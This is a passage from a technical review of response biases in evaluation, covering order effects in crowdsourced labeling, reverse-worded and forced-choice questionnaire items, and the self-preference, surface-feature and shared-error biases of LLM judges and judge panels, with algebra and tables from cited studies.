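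Ho and Min also suggest leaving a gap between the conditions, or choosing each condition at random without regard to the previous one. A gap won't help if workers have permanently learned something, such as the detailed guidelines. Random choice gives some workers the same condition twice, which helps the researcher estimate how the first exposure affects the second. Comparing the results of the first and second sessions can reveal a problem, but it isn't a reliable test, because sampling noise can make the results differ and opposite errors can make them agree.

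With more than two conditions, researchers can use a neighbor-balanced design, as for rubric levels. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, described how to construct such designs. For four conditions, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough. Researchers can then estimate how much each condition affects the next one and subtract that effect. The simplest version of this correction assumes that a condition has the same after-effect whatever follows it.

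Some researchers deliberately leave the order unbalanced. *The influence of error detection and error significance* asked people to rate their own accuracy in one condition but not in the other. The researchers expected the habit of checking to persist after the rating condition, so they always ran that condition second. This prevented carry-over, but they could not separate the effect of rating from the effect of time on the task.

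Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, argues that context also affects judgments in separate groups, because a person who experiences only one condition judges it in the context that condition creates. A worker who sees only weak chatbot answers, for example, may come to treat a mediocre one as good. Greenwald recommends the design whose context is closest to the one in which the results will apply. If users will compare several chatbots, workers should probably see several too, even though this allows carry-over.

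### Biases that remain in every order

Eickhoff also induced three biases that do not depend on order. Adding a few uninformative details about a document barely changed how often workers called it relevant, but marking those details "unknown" lowered the rate from 59% to 44%. Showing workers how earlier workers had voted reduced accuracy from 80% to 76%, because later workers followed early mistakes.

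In the third case, workers ranked three documents, only one of which was relevant. One irrelevant document came first in 12% of rankings when the other was unrelated to it, and in 35% when the other was similar but worse. The documents appeared in random order, so shuffling did not remove this effect. To remove it, the evaluator has to change which documents are in the set, for example by leaving out the worse irrelevant one.

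Combining differently biased designs did not help much either. On 4,500 topic-document pairs, the four biased designs, including the one that showed uninformative details first, were 63 to 71% accurate. A majority vote of the four reached 69%, while the ordinary design reached 79%. If the errors had been independent, the vote should have reached about 76%. Some of the shared errors probably came from difficult documents that confused workers under any design.

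*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues) offers 12 questions for finding such problems before collecting data. These include whether the task reveals other people's opinions and whether workers may favor items they already like. For the second problem, the paper suggests asking workers how much they like each item and checking whether this predicts their verdicts.

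## Reverse-worded items in questionnaires

Researchers can cancel acquiescence by using reversed statements, as in the capital punishment example. In *True or False?*, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019) give the pair "Once I've started working on a task, nothing can distract me" and "I get distracted very easily".

### Two answers, two unknowns

Let t be the respondent's position on the trait and a the respondent's acquiescence, both counted from the midpoint of the scale. The two answers are then

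regular statement: t + a

reversed statement: −t + a

Half the difference between the two answers gives the student's focus, t, and their average minus the scale's midpoint gives the tendency to agree, a. On a five-point scale with its midpoint at 3, a fairly focused student (t = 1) who also tends to agree (a = 1) marks 5 on the first statement and 3 on the second. Half the difference is 1, and the average is 4, which is 1 above the midpoint. An equally focused student without the habit of agreeing marks 4 and 2, and half the difference is again 1. With only the first statement, the researcher would have scored these two students 5 and 4.

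Now add social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself in a way that others would approve of. Most people would rather seem focused than distractible, so this tendency, s, raises the first answer and lowers the second:

regular statement: t + s + a

reversed statement: −t − s + a

Half the sum is still a, but half the difference is now t + s. Reversing the wording removes a, the bias that ignores the wording's direction, but leaves all of s, the bias that follows the trait.

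| Respondent | t | s | a | Regular | Reversed | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused and candid | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Focused and candid, agrees easily | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average, wants to look good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average, wants to look good, agrees easily | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The candid respondent in the first row and the flattering one in the third give the same two answers, so no calculation on those answers can tell them apart. Adding more pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate of t + s more precise. In the earlier decomposition, a is the form-dependent error and s is the shared error. For a trait people would rather not have, such as anxiety, s is negative.

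### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

The derivation assumes that the two statements are true opposites, that they reflect the trait equally strongly, and that acquiescence affects them equally. Suppose instead that the reversed answer is −kt + ma. Half the difference is then

(1 + k)t/2 + (1 − m)a/2,

and half the sum is

(1 − k)t/2 + (1 + m)a/2.

Unequal strength does little harm to the trait score, because it shrinks t by the same factor for everyone, but it distorts the estimate of acquiescence. If k is 0.6, a respondent with t = 1 and no acquiescence seems to have an acquiescence of 0.2 points. Unequal acquiescence is worse for the trait score. If acquiescence shifts the reversed answer only half as much as the regular one (m = 0.5), a/4 remains in the trait score after the subtraction. The ends of the scale also cause error. A respondent with t = 2 and a = 1 would need to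 mark 6 on the regular statement, but can only mark 5. The reversed answer is 2, so half the difference is 1.5 instead of 2.

Many statements that seem to be opposites are not. The review *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025) discusses an example from Kam and colleagues, who asked people about their height. A person of average height sensibly disagrees with both "I am tall" and "I am short", and might mark 2 for each on a five-point scale. Half the difference between the ratings is 0, which correctly indicates average height, but their average of 2 looks like a habit of disagreeing. The same person agrees with both "I am not tall" and "I am not short", which looks like a habit of agreeing. Most traits have a middle ground like this, although word pairs such as "alive" and "dead" do not.

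Psychologists usually check a questionnaire with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying factors that could explain why some answers go together. The standard model assumes that each answer rises or falls in a straight line with the trait. People of medium height break this assumption if they reject both the statement that they are tall and the statement that they are short. The analysis may then report two factors, such as "tallness" and "shortness", where there is only one trait. The review concludes that an answer can be logical even if it doesn't fit the statistical model. It presents this as a hypothesis to test for most questionnaires, since few studies have measured how much these features of language matter.

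Negations also cause plain mistakes. Someone who enjoys attention may read "I do not like being center of attention", decide that they do like it, and mark "agree".

### Telling acquiescence from carelessness

A careless respondent with t = 1 who overlooks a reversal and an acquiescent respondent with t = 0 and a = 1 both mark 4 on both statements. Half the difference is 0 for each of them, which is the correct trait score only for the acquiescent respondent. If a respondent overlooks a share f of the reversed statements, the trait score shrinks from t to t(1 − f). Reversal therefore cancels acquiescence but introduces an error from carelessness that a questionnaire with only regular statements would not have had.

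Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert (2013), in *Reversed Item Bias*, tried to separate these two causes from a third, confirmation bias. A question about being talkative brings talkative moments to mind, and these memories may affect later answers. If the first question shifts the whole set by c, the answers to the regular and reversed items become t + c and −t − c, and half the difference is t + c. Like social desirability, this bias remains after subtraction within one questionnaire. Unlike desirability, it can cancel in a group average if half the respondents start with a regular statement and half with a reversed one.

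In the first experiment, 306 British adults rated four statements about self-esteem on a seven-point scale. The researchers either alternated regular and reversed statements, put a block of four in one direction before the others, or spread them among unrelated statements. They also varied the direction of the first statement. To measure acquiescence separately, they averaged each person's answers to 48 statements on unrelated subjects, such as fashion and shopping.

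Acquiescence had the same effect in all three arrangements of the statements but accounted for a negligible share of the variation in answers. The remaining inconsistency had a variance of 0.10 when the statements were spread out, 0.17 when they alternated, and 0.37 when a block in one direction came first. Carelessness would produce this pattern, because a run of similar statements leads people to expect another. However, spreading the statements out also increased the random error in each answer. Respondents whose first statement was reversed reported self-esteem about 0.29 points lower.

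A second experiment, with 595 Americans and six statements about optimism, only partly confirmed these results. People who failed an attention check, a statement that asked them not to mark any answer, answered less consistently. The arrangement made no clear difference to this effect, but only about 25 people (4.2%) failed the check, so the test was weak. The direction of the first statement had no effect this time. Inconsistency made up 8 to 9% of the variation in the two experiments, and most of it in the second remained unexplained after accounting for acquiescence and the attention check. An inconsistent pair of answers is therefore poor evidence of acquiescence in particular.

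Weijters and colleagues still recommend balanced scales, which have equal numbers of regular and reversed statements. They advise against the common practice of adding a few reversed statements to a long list of regular ones, because respondents are then most likely to overlook the reversal.

### The case against mixing directions

In *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018) had 374 Spanish adults complete three versions of a 20-item questionnaire about self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with tasks and obstacles. One version had only regular statements, one had only reversed statements, and one had ten of each. Participants took the versions at least a week apart, in one of six orders.

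| Version | Mean score (possible range 20 to 100) | Cronbach's alpha | Fit of a one-factor model (CFI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regular | 72.1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| All reversed, after recoding | 77.3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Half and half | 74.2 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the answers to different items correlate, and a CFI of 1 means a perfect fit. The version that mixed regular and reverse-worded items did worse on both measures, and Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues advise against combining the two types.

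The t and a model predicts both declines even if the mixed version is the better measure. When all statements run in the same direction, every answer contains t + a. Acquiescence then makes the answers more alike, which raises alpha, and a single factor can account for both t and a. When the directions differ, t and a combine differently in the regular and reversed statements, so one factor is no longer enough. A model with separate factors for the two kinds of statement fitted the mixed version well, with a CFI of 0.94.

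Other parts of the argument are also weak. The researchers expected the mixed version to produce more varied scores if it reduced acquiescence, but removing a source of differences between people should normally reduce variation. The mixed version's scores did vary the least, though the three variances did not differ significantly. Its mean of 74.2 isn't evidence of a defect either, because it is close to 74.7, the midpoint between the other two means. People reject a harsh statement more firmly than they accept a mild one. In one pair, 38% fully agreed that they could organize their own work, while 48% fully disagreed that they were incapable of it. Mixing the two kinds of statement averages out this effect of wording.

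The paper also reports that the differences in means disappear after an adjustment for verbal comprehension, but the adjusted means in the sayings test are 71.8, 77.4 and 74.3, so the gaps are as large as before. People with better verbal skills gave slightly more consistent scores across versions, with correlations below 0.2.

The correlations between versions are better evidence for the critics. If acquiescence were the only problem, the mixed version should correlate more strongly with the regular and reversed versions than those two do with each other, especially as it shares half its statements with each. But it correlated at 0.62 with the regular version and 0.66 with the reversed one, while those two correlated at 0.62 with each other. Something besides acquiescence made the mixed answers noisier, and confusion from switching between regular and reversed statements would explain it.

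### Validity as a better test

Alpha and model fit only compare answers within the same questionnaire, so a bias that all the answers share can improve both. Primi and colleagues used an outside standard, the language and mathematics test results of 12,987 students in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The students rated themselves on five broad traits, such as conscientiousness and openness, with equal numbers of regular and reversed statements for each trait.

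To estimate each student's acquiescence, the researchers averaged the student's answers to 54 pairs of opposite statements before recoding them. The typical student scored 2.92, close to the neutral value of 3, but the standard deviation was 0.35 points. The researchers then subtracted each student's average from all of that student's answers. The table shows averages across the five traits.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
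|---|---|---|
| Correlation with language score, regular statements | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with language score, reversed statements | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with math score, regular statements | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Correlation with math score, reversed statements | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Alpha, regular statements | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Alpha, reversed statements | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Correlation between regular and reversed scores | 0.26 | 0.70 |

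Alpha fell as the scores from regular statements became better predictors, which supports the suspicion that acquiescence had inflated alpha. A factor analysis clearly recovered only three of the five traits before the correction and all five afterward. A small part of the rise from 0.26 to 0.70 is mechanical, because the average that the researchers subtract from each answer includes that answer.

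Students who agree with everything tend to do slightly worse in school. This weakens the correlation between achievement and the regular statements, where agreeing raises the trait score, and strengthens it for the reversed statements, where agreeing lowers the score. The psychologist Lee Cronbach predicted in 1946 that acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, would make "false" items more valid than "true" ones. The higher raw correlation for reversed statements is useful to someone who only wants to predict grades, but part of it comes from acquiescence rather than the trait.

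The total score on a balanced scale does not need this correction, because the subtraction lowers the regular scores by exactly as much as it raises the recoded reversed ones. The published correlations imply that the balanced total would correlate with language scores at about 0.18, whether calculated from the raw or the corrected halves. That is more than double the correlation for regular statements alone.

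Primi and colleagues also found that adding scores from the reversed statements to a regression on scores from the regular ones raised the explained variation in language scores from 4.6% to 12.9%. This increase overstates how much the reversed statements add to the measurement of the traits, because a regression with both sets of scores can also use acquiescence itself to predict low achievement.

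Hernández-Dorado, Vigil-Colet and colleagues (2021), in *Is Correcting for Acquiescence Increasing the External Validity of Personality Test Scores?*, found much smaller gains. In their simulations, the correction accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in how far the estimated validity fell short of the true value, while the number of items accounted for 38%. But at least a quarter of the items in every simulated scale were reversed, so much of the acquiescence had already canceled out. Among 65 students, correcting a balanced six-item anxiety scale changed its correlation with exam marks from −0.37 to −0.39. The gain was larger for an aggression questionnaire given to 532 students, with the correlation with a reasoning test going from −0.10 to −0.15.

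### Scales that are only partly balanced

Many questionnaires have more regular than reversed statements. With eight regular and four reversed, the average after recoding is

(8(t + a) + 4(t − a))/12 = t + a/3,

so a third of the acquiescence remains. The simplest remedy is to average the two groups separately and give each half the weight. This removes a completely, under the same assumptions as before. The four reversed answers now count for more, which raises the variance of the random error by an eighth if every item is equally noisy.

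A random-intercept model makes the correction statistically. It describes person j's answer to item i, before any recoding, as

xᵢⱼ = λᵢtⱼ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where the loading λᵢ is positive for regular statements and negative for reversed ones, and eᵢⱼ is random error. Each person has their own baseline, aⱼ, which shifts all of that person's answers equally. The loadings can differ, so the statements don't have to reflect the trait equally strongly. An exploratory method drops the assumption that acquiescence affects all items equally. It first adds up the unrecoded answers to a balanced subset of items, so that the trait roughly cancels and mostly acquiescence is left. The correlation of each item with this sum then shows how strongly acquiescence affects that item.

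de la Fuente and Abad (2020), in *Comparing Methods for Modeling Acquiescence in Multidimensional Partially Balanced Scales*, tested both methods on artificial data for two traits, with about two thirds of the statements regular, under 486 sets of conditions. The table gives the typical error in the estimated loadings, which run from −1 to 1.

| What the method estimates | Condition | Exploratory method | Random intercept |
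|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the trait | Reversed items as strong as regular ones | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| Effect of the trait | Reversed items clearly weaker | 0.077 | 0.047 |
| Effect of acquiescence | Both kinds of item equally affected | 0.098 | 0.016 |
| Effect of acquiescence | Regular items affected much more | 0.123 | 0.104 |

The random intercept is the safer choice, particularly when the reversed statements are weak, but its advantage in measuring acquiescence nearly disappears when its main assumption fails. The artificial respondents never misread a statement or tried to look good, so errors in real data are likely to be larger.

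Neither method works on a scale with no reversed statements. Every answer then contains t + a, and the researcher cannot separate the two without outside information, such as the unrelated statements that Weijters and colleagues used.

### Forced choice as an answer to desirability

Reversed statements leave s alone because they change its sign along with the sign of the trait. Forced choice instead puts two or more statements about different traits side by side and asks which describes the respondent best. Suppose "I plan ahead" and "I make friends easily" are equally flattering. Their appeal to a respondent is t₁ + s + a and t₂ + s + a, and the choice depends on the difference:

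(t₁ + s + a) − (t₂ + s + a) = t₁ − t₂.

Both biases cancel, but so does the respondent's overall level. Someone with trait values of 2 and 1 makes the same choice as someone with −1 and −2, although the first is higher on both traits. If each choice simply adds a point to one trait, everybody ends up with the same total. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, show which of a person's traits are strongest but not whether one person plans ahead more than another. They also create spurious negative correlations between traits. If the scores on five traits vary equally, the correlations between them must average −0.25, regardless of how the traits are actually related.

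To recover the overall level, the test designer can pair a regular statement with a reversed one, such as "I plan ahead" and "I find it hard to make friends". The difference is then

(t₁ + s + a) − (−t₂ − s + a) = t₁ + t₂ + 2s.

Unlike the matched pair, this pair measures the sum of the traits, but one statement is clearly more flattering, so desirability affects the choice again. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the central dilemma of forced-choice design.

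Modern scoring reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The Thurstonian item response model breaks a ranking of three statements into three pairwise comparisons and estimates the trait values that make all of a person's choices most probable. These estimates can be used to compare people, but they are unreliable if every pair contains statements in the same direction with similar loadings. Simulations that Li, Zhang and colleagues cite suggest that mixing directions in 20% of the blocks can be enough, and that going beyond 60% adds little. Their own experiment compared four tests built from the same pool of statements. Stricter matching for desirability made a test harder to fake, while more mixed blocks brought its scores closer to those from ordinary ratings. A test that compromised between the two gave adequate results for both.

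### How well forced choice resists faking

Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020), in *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, randomly assigned 1,867 people to one of three questionnaire formats. The formats were ordinary ratings, blocks of three statements matched for desirability, and a version of the blocks in which seven contained one statement more desirable than the rest. Participants first answered honestly and later tried to make a good impression. Their scores shifted most with ratings, less with the partly mismatched blocks, and least with the fully matched blocks, which still did not prevent faking completely.

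Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, find that forced choice helps but differ on how much. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* found that high stakes raised forced-choice scores by only 0.06 standard deviations. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, made the comparison fairer by including only studies that tested matching versions of both formats.

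| Increase in scores from honest to faked answers | Forced choice | Ordinary ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.41 SD | 0.75 SD |
| Traits desirable in the situation | 0.61 SD | 0.99 SD |

Forced choice thus prevented a little under half of the overall increase. The two formats predicted outside criteria about equally well overall, but forced choice did better when people were faking. The gap between 0.06 and 0.41 may partly reflect the mix of studies, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) found more faking in experiments than in real hiring.

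*It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, covers 49 samples and confirms the trade-off that the algebra predicts. Blocks of equally desirable statements were more likely to produce ipsative scores. More ipsative tests resisted faking better but measured the intended traits less well, and statistical scoring did not fully solve this unless some blocks were unequal in desirability. For conscientiousness, Martínez and Salgado had found the opposite effect on faking, which raised scores by 1.27 standard deviations on fully ipsative tests and by 0.49 on "quasi-ipsative" ones, whose scores don't have to add up to the same total. Chawota and colleagues compared each forced-choice test with a matching set of ratings, so differences between questionnaires are less likely to explain their result, but the conflict remains unresolved.

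Forced choice is also somewhat less precise than ratings. *Comparing the validity of trait estimates from the multidimensional forced-choice format* (2020) reports that it was less reliable, both within one test and when people took the test again.

Some faking survives because a statement's desirability, s, is not fixed. He, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Faking modeling for forced choice measures in personality assessment*, point out that it changes with the setting and with the statements beside it. "I plan ahead" and "I make friends easily" may be equally flattering in general, but an applicant for an accounting job will probably see planning as the better choice. The s terms then don't cancel in the difference t₁ − t₂ + s₁ − s₂, because the statements were matched for a general audience and not for this applicant.

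Researchers can also try to estimate s and subtract it. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* describes one approach, which treats whatever raises the answers on all the desirable traits together as an "ideal-employee" factor. This can reduce the distortion from faking, but a person who really is both diligent and friendly may lose some credit for those traits. Another approach specifies how desirable each possible answer is and estimates how closely a respondent follows that pattern. This approach assumes, as *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* acknowledges, that all respondents see the same answers as desirable.

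## Biases that survive every listed symmetry

Swapping the order of two answers does not remove a judge's preference for citations, because the citations move with the answer. Similarly, reversing a questionnaire statement does not remove social desirability bias, because respondents who want to appear to have a trait can still agree with the statement and disagree with its reversal. Symmetrization also fails when the evaluator omitted the relevant change from the list, when all the judges or wordings in an ensemble make the same error, or when a feature that seemed irrelevant does affect quality.

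### Features that move with the answer

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 biases. Seven concern the surface of an answer: length, citations, formatting, confident tone, flattery of the user, cheerfulness and specific-looking detail. Two concern the author's stated gender or race, and one is position bias. The remaining two come from the surrounding text: a claim that most people prefer a certain answer, and a pause for thought between the answers that makes the second look like a correction of the first. An order swap cancels position bias and the effect of the pause, because both depend on where an answer appears, but it leaves the other ten, which stay with an answer when it moves.

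For the surface biases, a language model rewrote pairs that people had already judged, adding the feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. The percentages below are the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite. The last two columns count changed verdicts across all 12 biases.

| Judge | Citations | Confident tone | Formatting | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
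|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 384 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 17.6% | 444 | 222 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 41.1% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 62.5% | 68.4% | 53.2% | 1,251 | 352 |

Prometheus did worst, although its developers trained it specifically for judging. The percentages alone exaggerate the bias of the better judges, because random changes in a judge's verdicts also turn some correct ones into wrong ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, a net loss of about 2% of all cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost nine correct verdicts for every one it gained.

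Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models. A high score for its own work isn't enough to show this, because the work may be better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore used human ratings as a reference and fitted the regression

judge's score = α + β · (human score) + γ · (own answer) + λ · (same family),

with further terms for each judge's strictness and each quality rated. The last two variables are 1 when the description applies and 0 otherwise, so γ is the bonus a judge gives itself and λ is the bonus it gives other models from the same developer. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the model that wrote it and 0.40 from the same judge if an unrelated model wrote it.

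Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models favored their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favored answers from other models in their own families. The bonuses were around 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a gap of that size can decide which of two strong models ranks higher. The method assumes that people and judges share all other biases. If a judge favors long answers more than people do and writes short ones, the regression can miss its self-preference.

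*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports a much larger figure. Four language models made 8,000 comparisons between dictionary definitions without being told their sources, which were five established dictionaries and the four models themselves. Self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points. The two studies' figures are hard to compare because a choice between two texts magnifies small differences. A judge that rates its own definition only 0.02 higher every time will choose it every time. Because the four models were the only judges, their verdicts don't establish how good the definitions were.

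Language bias can be measured against a firmer standard because the test questions have known answers. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% of the time when the other answer is correct has a 20-point preference for English. The researchers averaged over both answer orders for every judge except GPT-5.1, so they mostly measured the bias that remains after an order swap.

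Most judges favored English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus 14B almost always favored the language of the question. A preference for predictable text plausibly contributes to this bias but does not seem to fully explain it in M-Prometheus, where preference and predictability had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 in magnitude, and language still affected the choice among pairs of answers with the same difference in predictability.

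### Changes nobody listed

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested a detector that checks a judge's verdict for bias and prompts the judge to reconsider. Its developers had trained it on position, length, claims of popularity and emotional tone. Yin and colleagues tested it on three biases it had not been trained on: citations, confident tone and formatting. Across three judges and these three biases, the detector lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations, by up to 2.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy for all three judges on citations, by 2.4 to 10.8 points, so training on one set of biases sometimes helps with another, but not reliably.

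Xu and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion in the internal states of three open models. They recorded these states as the models scored an answer with and without an irrelevant cue, and used the average difference as a direction for that cue. Adding the direction to the state for an unaltered answer lowered its score as the cue did, and subtracting it from the state for an altered answer brought the score back to nearly normal. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias had an effect 2 to 2.5 times smaller than the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than a random one. The biases thus share part of their mechanism, and a correction for one will remove only part of another.

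The directions also helped predict which scores would fall because of a cue. On three benchmarks held out of training, the predictor ranked an affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. The test used new subject matter but the same seven kinds of cue, so it provides little evidence about biases that nobody has listed.

Averaging scores over the favorable and unfavorable versions of a cue may not cancel its effect either. Suppose an evaluator shows each answer once with a note that most reviewers found it helpful and once with a note that most found it unhelpful. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the critical note lowered scores by 1.56 points on average, but the favorable note also lowered them, by 0.46. The mean of the two is about a point below the score without a note. An equal shift for every answer wouldn't affect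 a ranking, but the critical note's effect ranged from −1.03 points on medical questions to −2.46 on commonsense questions.

### Errors that all the judges share

The earlier formula for judge panels leaves out any bias that every judge shares. The variance of the sum of n judges' errors has n terms of σ², the variance of each error, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between two errors. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean, σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If every judge's error also has the same average b, the panel's mean squared error is

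b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Only the term containing n shrinks as the panel grows. With b = 0.5, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.4, the mean squared error is 1.25 for one judge, 0.72 for nine and 0.65 for an unlimited number. The common bias b stays the same, and it doesn't affect ρ either, because a correlation describes how errors vary around their average. A panel can have uncorrelated errors and still rate every answer half a point too high.

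Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine models from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. A judge made an error when it disagreed with the human majority. The average correlation between errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

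independent ones. With the same average correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would be right 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although an evaluator needs the correct labels to know which judge is best. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

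Symmetrization would barely change the panel's effective size. The panel was equivalent to 2.17 independent judges when the instructions were reworded, 2.15 when the labels were in reverse order, and 1.94 when the judges reasoned before answering. Choosing judges from different developers did not help much either, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That comparison favors people, because their majority defines the correct answer and the group is therefore always counted as right.

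Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including one that weights judges by their known accuracy. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The figure of 2.18 applies only to an equal-weight average, so Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote is too strong. Suppose the first judge's score is q + z and the second's is q + 2z, where q is quality and z is an error that varies from answer to answer. The errors have a correlation of 1, so the two judges count as only one, yet twice the first score minus the second is exactly q. This works only if the shared error affects the judges to different degrees. If it affects them all equally, any weights that preserve q also preserve the error.

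Self-preference differs from judge to judge, so a panel reduces it. If one of nine judges wrote an answer, averaging cuts that judge's bonus to a ninth. If all nine favor their own answers equally and the panel grades only its own members, each member gets the same bonus and the ranking doesn't change. A tenth model from outside the panel is at a disadvantage because it gets no bonus. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) addresses preferences of this kind by adjusting the judges to reduce their disagreement, but this can't remove an error that all the judges share.

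### Features that only seem irrelevant

Features such as real citations and clear formatting can make an answer better, so a correction that treats them as pure bias removes some of the credit for quality, as a length correction can. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), by Xu, Zeng, Paisley and Zhao, reports that the same correction for surface features improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes attractive answers to the wrong question, but worsened them on SummEval and on Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers.

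The correction assumes that quality and the feature are uncorrelated. The researchers found that it helps only while their correlation stays below a crossing point, which lay between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the setup. A simple calculation gives similar values. Let quality and the feature both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r, and let each unit of the feature add β to the judge's score. The correction removes everything in the score that the feature predicts, which is β + r per unit instead of β. The corrected score then tracks quality better than the raw one only if

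β > r / (1 − 2r²),

for correlations between 0 and 0.7. With a weak bias of β = 0.25, the correction helps only if r is below 0.22. With β = 1, it helps up to r = 0.5. Strong biases are thus worth correcting even when the feature carries some quality, and weak ones often are not.

Checking whether an edit preserves quality is also hard. For JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the answers again after editing, and kept a pair only if Gemini's choice still matched the original human preference. Of the 500 pairs for each surface bias, 291 to 397 remained. Some of the removed pairs probably had edits that changed the meaning. But the check also removed 35 to 41% of the pairs in which the only edit was a short statement of the author's gender or race. The answers were otherwise unchanged, so in most of these cases either Gemini's choice must have differed from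 the human preference before the edit, or the statement must have changed its choice. The check therefore also removes pairs in which the added feature biased Gemini's choice, so the benchmark will understate any bias that Gemini shares with the judges being tested.

### Why the verdicts alone cannot settle the question

Afrin and Shihab proved that a panel's scores alone cannot separate quality from an error that all the judges share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves the same for comparisons between pairs of answers. Let θᵢ be the quality of answer i, xᵢ the amount of the suspect feature, and β the judge's bias toward it. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that i beats j are

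(θᵢ + βxᵢ) − (θⱼ + βxⱼ).

Replacing β with any other value β′, and each θᵢ with θᵢ + (β − β′)xᵢ, leaves every sum in the formula unchanged, so the predicted verdicts don't change either. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where the best fit was equally good, to four decimal places, for every value of the bias β. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. If a program still reports a corrected score, its value of β comes from its prior assumptions.

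Position bias doesn't have this problem because the evaluator can show the same answer in both positions. The answer's quality stays the same while its position changes, so no adjustment to θ can produce the same effect. AlpacaEval's length correction avoids the problem only by assuming that, after accounting for question difficulty, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

Collecting more verdicts can do harm by shrinking the error bars around the wrong value. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* warns that evaluations can become "more confidently wrong" when the method of combining judges is unsuitable. Its method estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves, without correct labels. This can reduce the influence of an erratic judge, but judges that share a bias may agree with each other and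 so look reliable.

### Human and verified labels

The most direct remedy is to add answers whose quality is known from outside the panel. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* uses them to decide whether to apply a correction for each judge, feature and task. With ten or more trusted answers, this test approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions, although the sample can't rule out a true rate of harmful approvals as high as 6%. For five cheap judges that were competent but biased, the correction raised the share of the best answers that appeared in the judge's top selection by 0.20 to 0.32. It made no difference for the strongest models.

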